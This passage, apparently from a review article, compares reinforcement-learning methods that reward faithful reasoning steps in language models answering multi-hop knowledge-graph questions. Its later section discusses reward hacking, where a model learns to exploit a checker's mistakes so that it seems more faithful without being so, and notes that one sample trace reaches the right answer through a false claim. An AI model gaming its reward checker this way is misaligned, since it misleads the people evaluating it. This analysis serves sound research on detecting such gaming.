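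Kansal and Jha report that a 14B model trained with reinforcement learning reached 83.62% accuracy, compared with 75.95% for a version fine-tuned on all the training questions. The training questions needed at most three links, yet accuracy rose by 7.5 points on questions with four links and 11.1 points on those with five. The researchers attribute this to the path reward, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the reward for answers.

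A test on an 8B model separates the effect of the path reward from that of the answer reward. Fine-tuning alone gave 70.86%, adding reinforcement learning with the answer reward gave 79.54%, and adding the path reward as well gave 82.20%. The path reward therefore contributed 2.7 points of the 11.3-point gain over fine-tuning alone. That contribution is uncertain, because combining the path reward with an ordinary answer reward, which has no penalty for wrong answers, gave 68.03%, about 11 points less than either reward alone.

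None of these results measure whether the steps were supported. One of the paper's sample traces, about a 17-year-old cancer patient, reaches the right answer but falsely describes her as "not yet of childbearing age". It also never mentions hydroxycarbamide, a drug on the question's knowledge-graph path, so the model must have reached the answer by another route.

### Rewarding only the necessary evidence

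*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude steps that are true but irrelevant. (Nie and colleagues' method is also called FaithRL.) A verifier accepts a step only if the step relies on the evidence needed to answer the question. Training reinforces only the accepted steps in responses with a positive advantage, and discourages only the rejected steps in responses with a negative advantage.

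In the Norvik Labs example, the necessary evidence is the first three triples, so the sentence about Oslo would earn no credit. A sentence repeating that Reyes was born in Turku would still earn credit. The method needs a record of the necessary evidence for each training question, which the formal queries in datasets such as CWQ could supply.

When Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, the share of accepted steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Rewards for answers alone produced no meaningful improvement.

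### Which checker measured the gains

If the same checker sets the reward and measures the result, a model that exploits the checker's mistakes will seem to have become more faithful. The studies differ in how well they guard against this.

| Study | Checker for the reward | Checker for the evaluation of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1 | Qwen3-32B |
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on labels from three judges | Qwen3.5-27B, one of those three judges |
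| Gui and colleagues | A verifier given the necessary evidence | Apparently the same verifier |
| Kansal and Jha | Overlap with the path's words | None |

Nie and colleagues have the most independent evaluation, because the training reward comes from HHEM-2.1 and the final score from Qwen3-32B. Exploiting a mistake that only HHEM-2.1 makes would not improve the final score. But Qwen3-32B also accepts supported sentences that add nothing, so the results are good evidence that the models wrote fewer unsupported sentences and weaker evidence that their reasoning became more useful.

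The evaluation in GRACE is only partly independent of the reward. The reward model learned from labels that Qwen3.5-27B helped produce, so a mistake that Qwen3.5-27B shared with the other judges could affect both the reward and the evaluation. The smaller model's 11-point gain over the same model trained on answers alone is probably too large to come only from shared mistakes, but the larger model's one-point gain could easily come from them alone.

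The rise to 82.5% in Gui and colleagues' work shows that the model learned to satisfy the verifier, but it may not have become more faithful. Kansal and Jha's accuracy gains don't show whether word overlap can detect unsupported steps, and the formula suggests that it can't.

All the checkers that tested for support read prose. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on company filings, adding triples to the evidence made a classifier from Vectara, which makes HHEM, considerably worse at finding hallucinations. A reward based on such a classifier might therefore be much less reliable for reasoning over a graph. People could check this by labeling traces written before and after training. If the checker wrongly accepted a larger share of the steps written after training, the model would have learned to exploit it.
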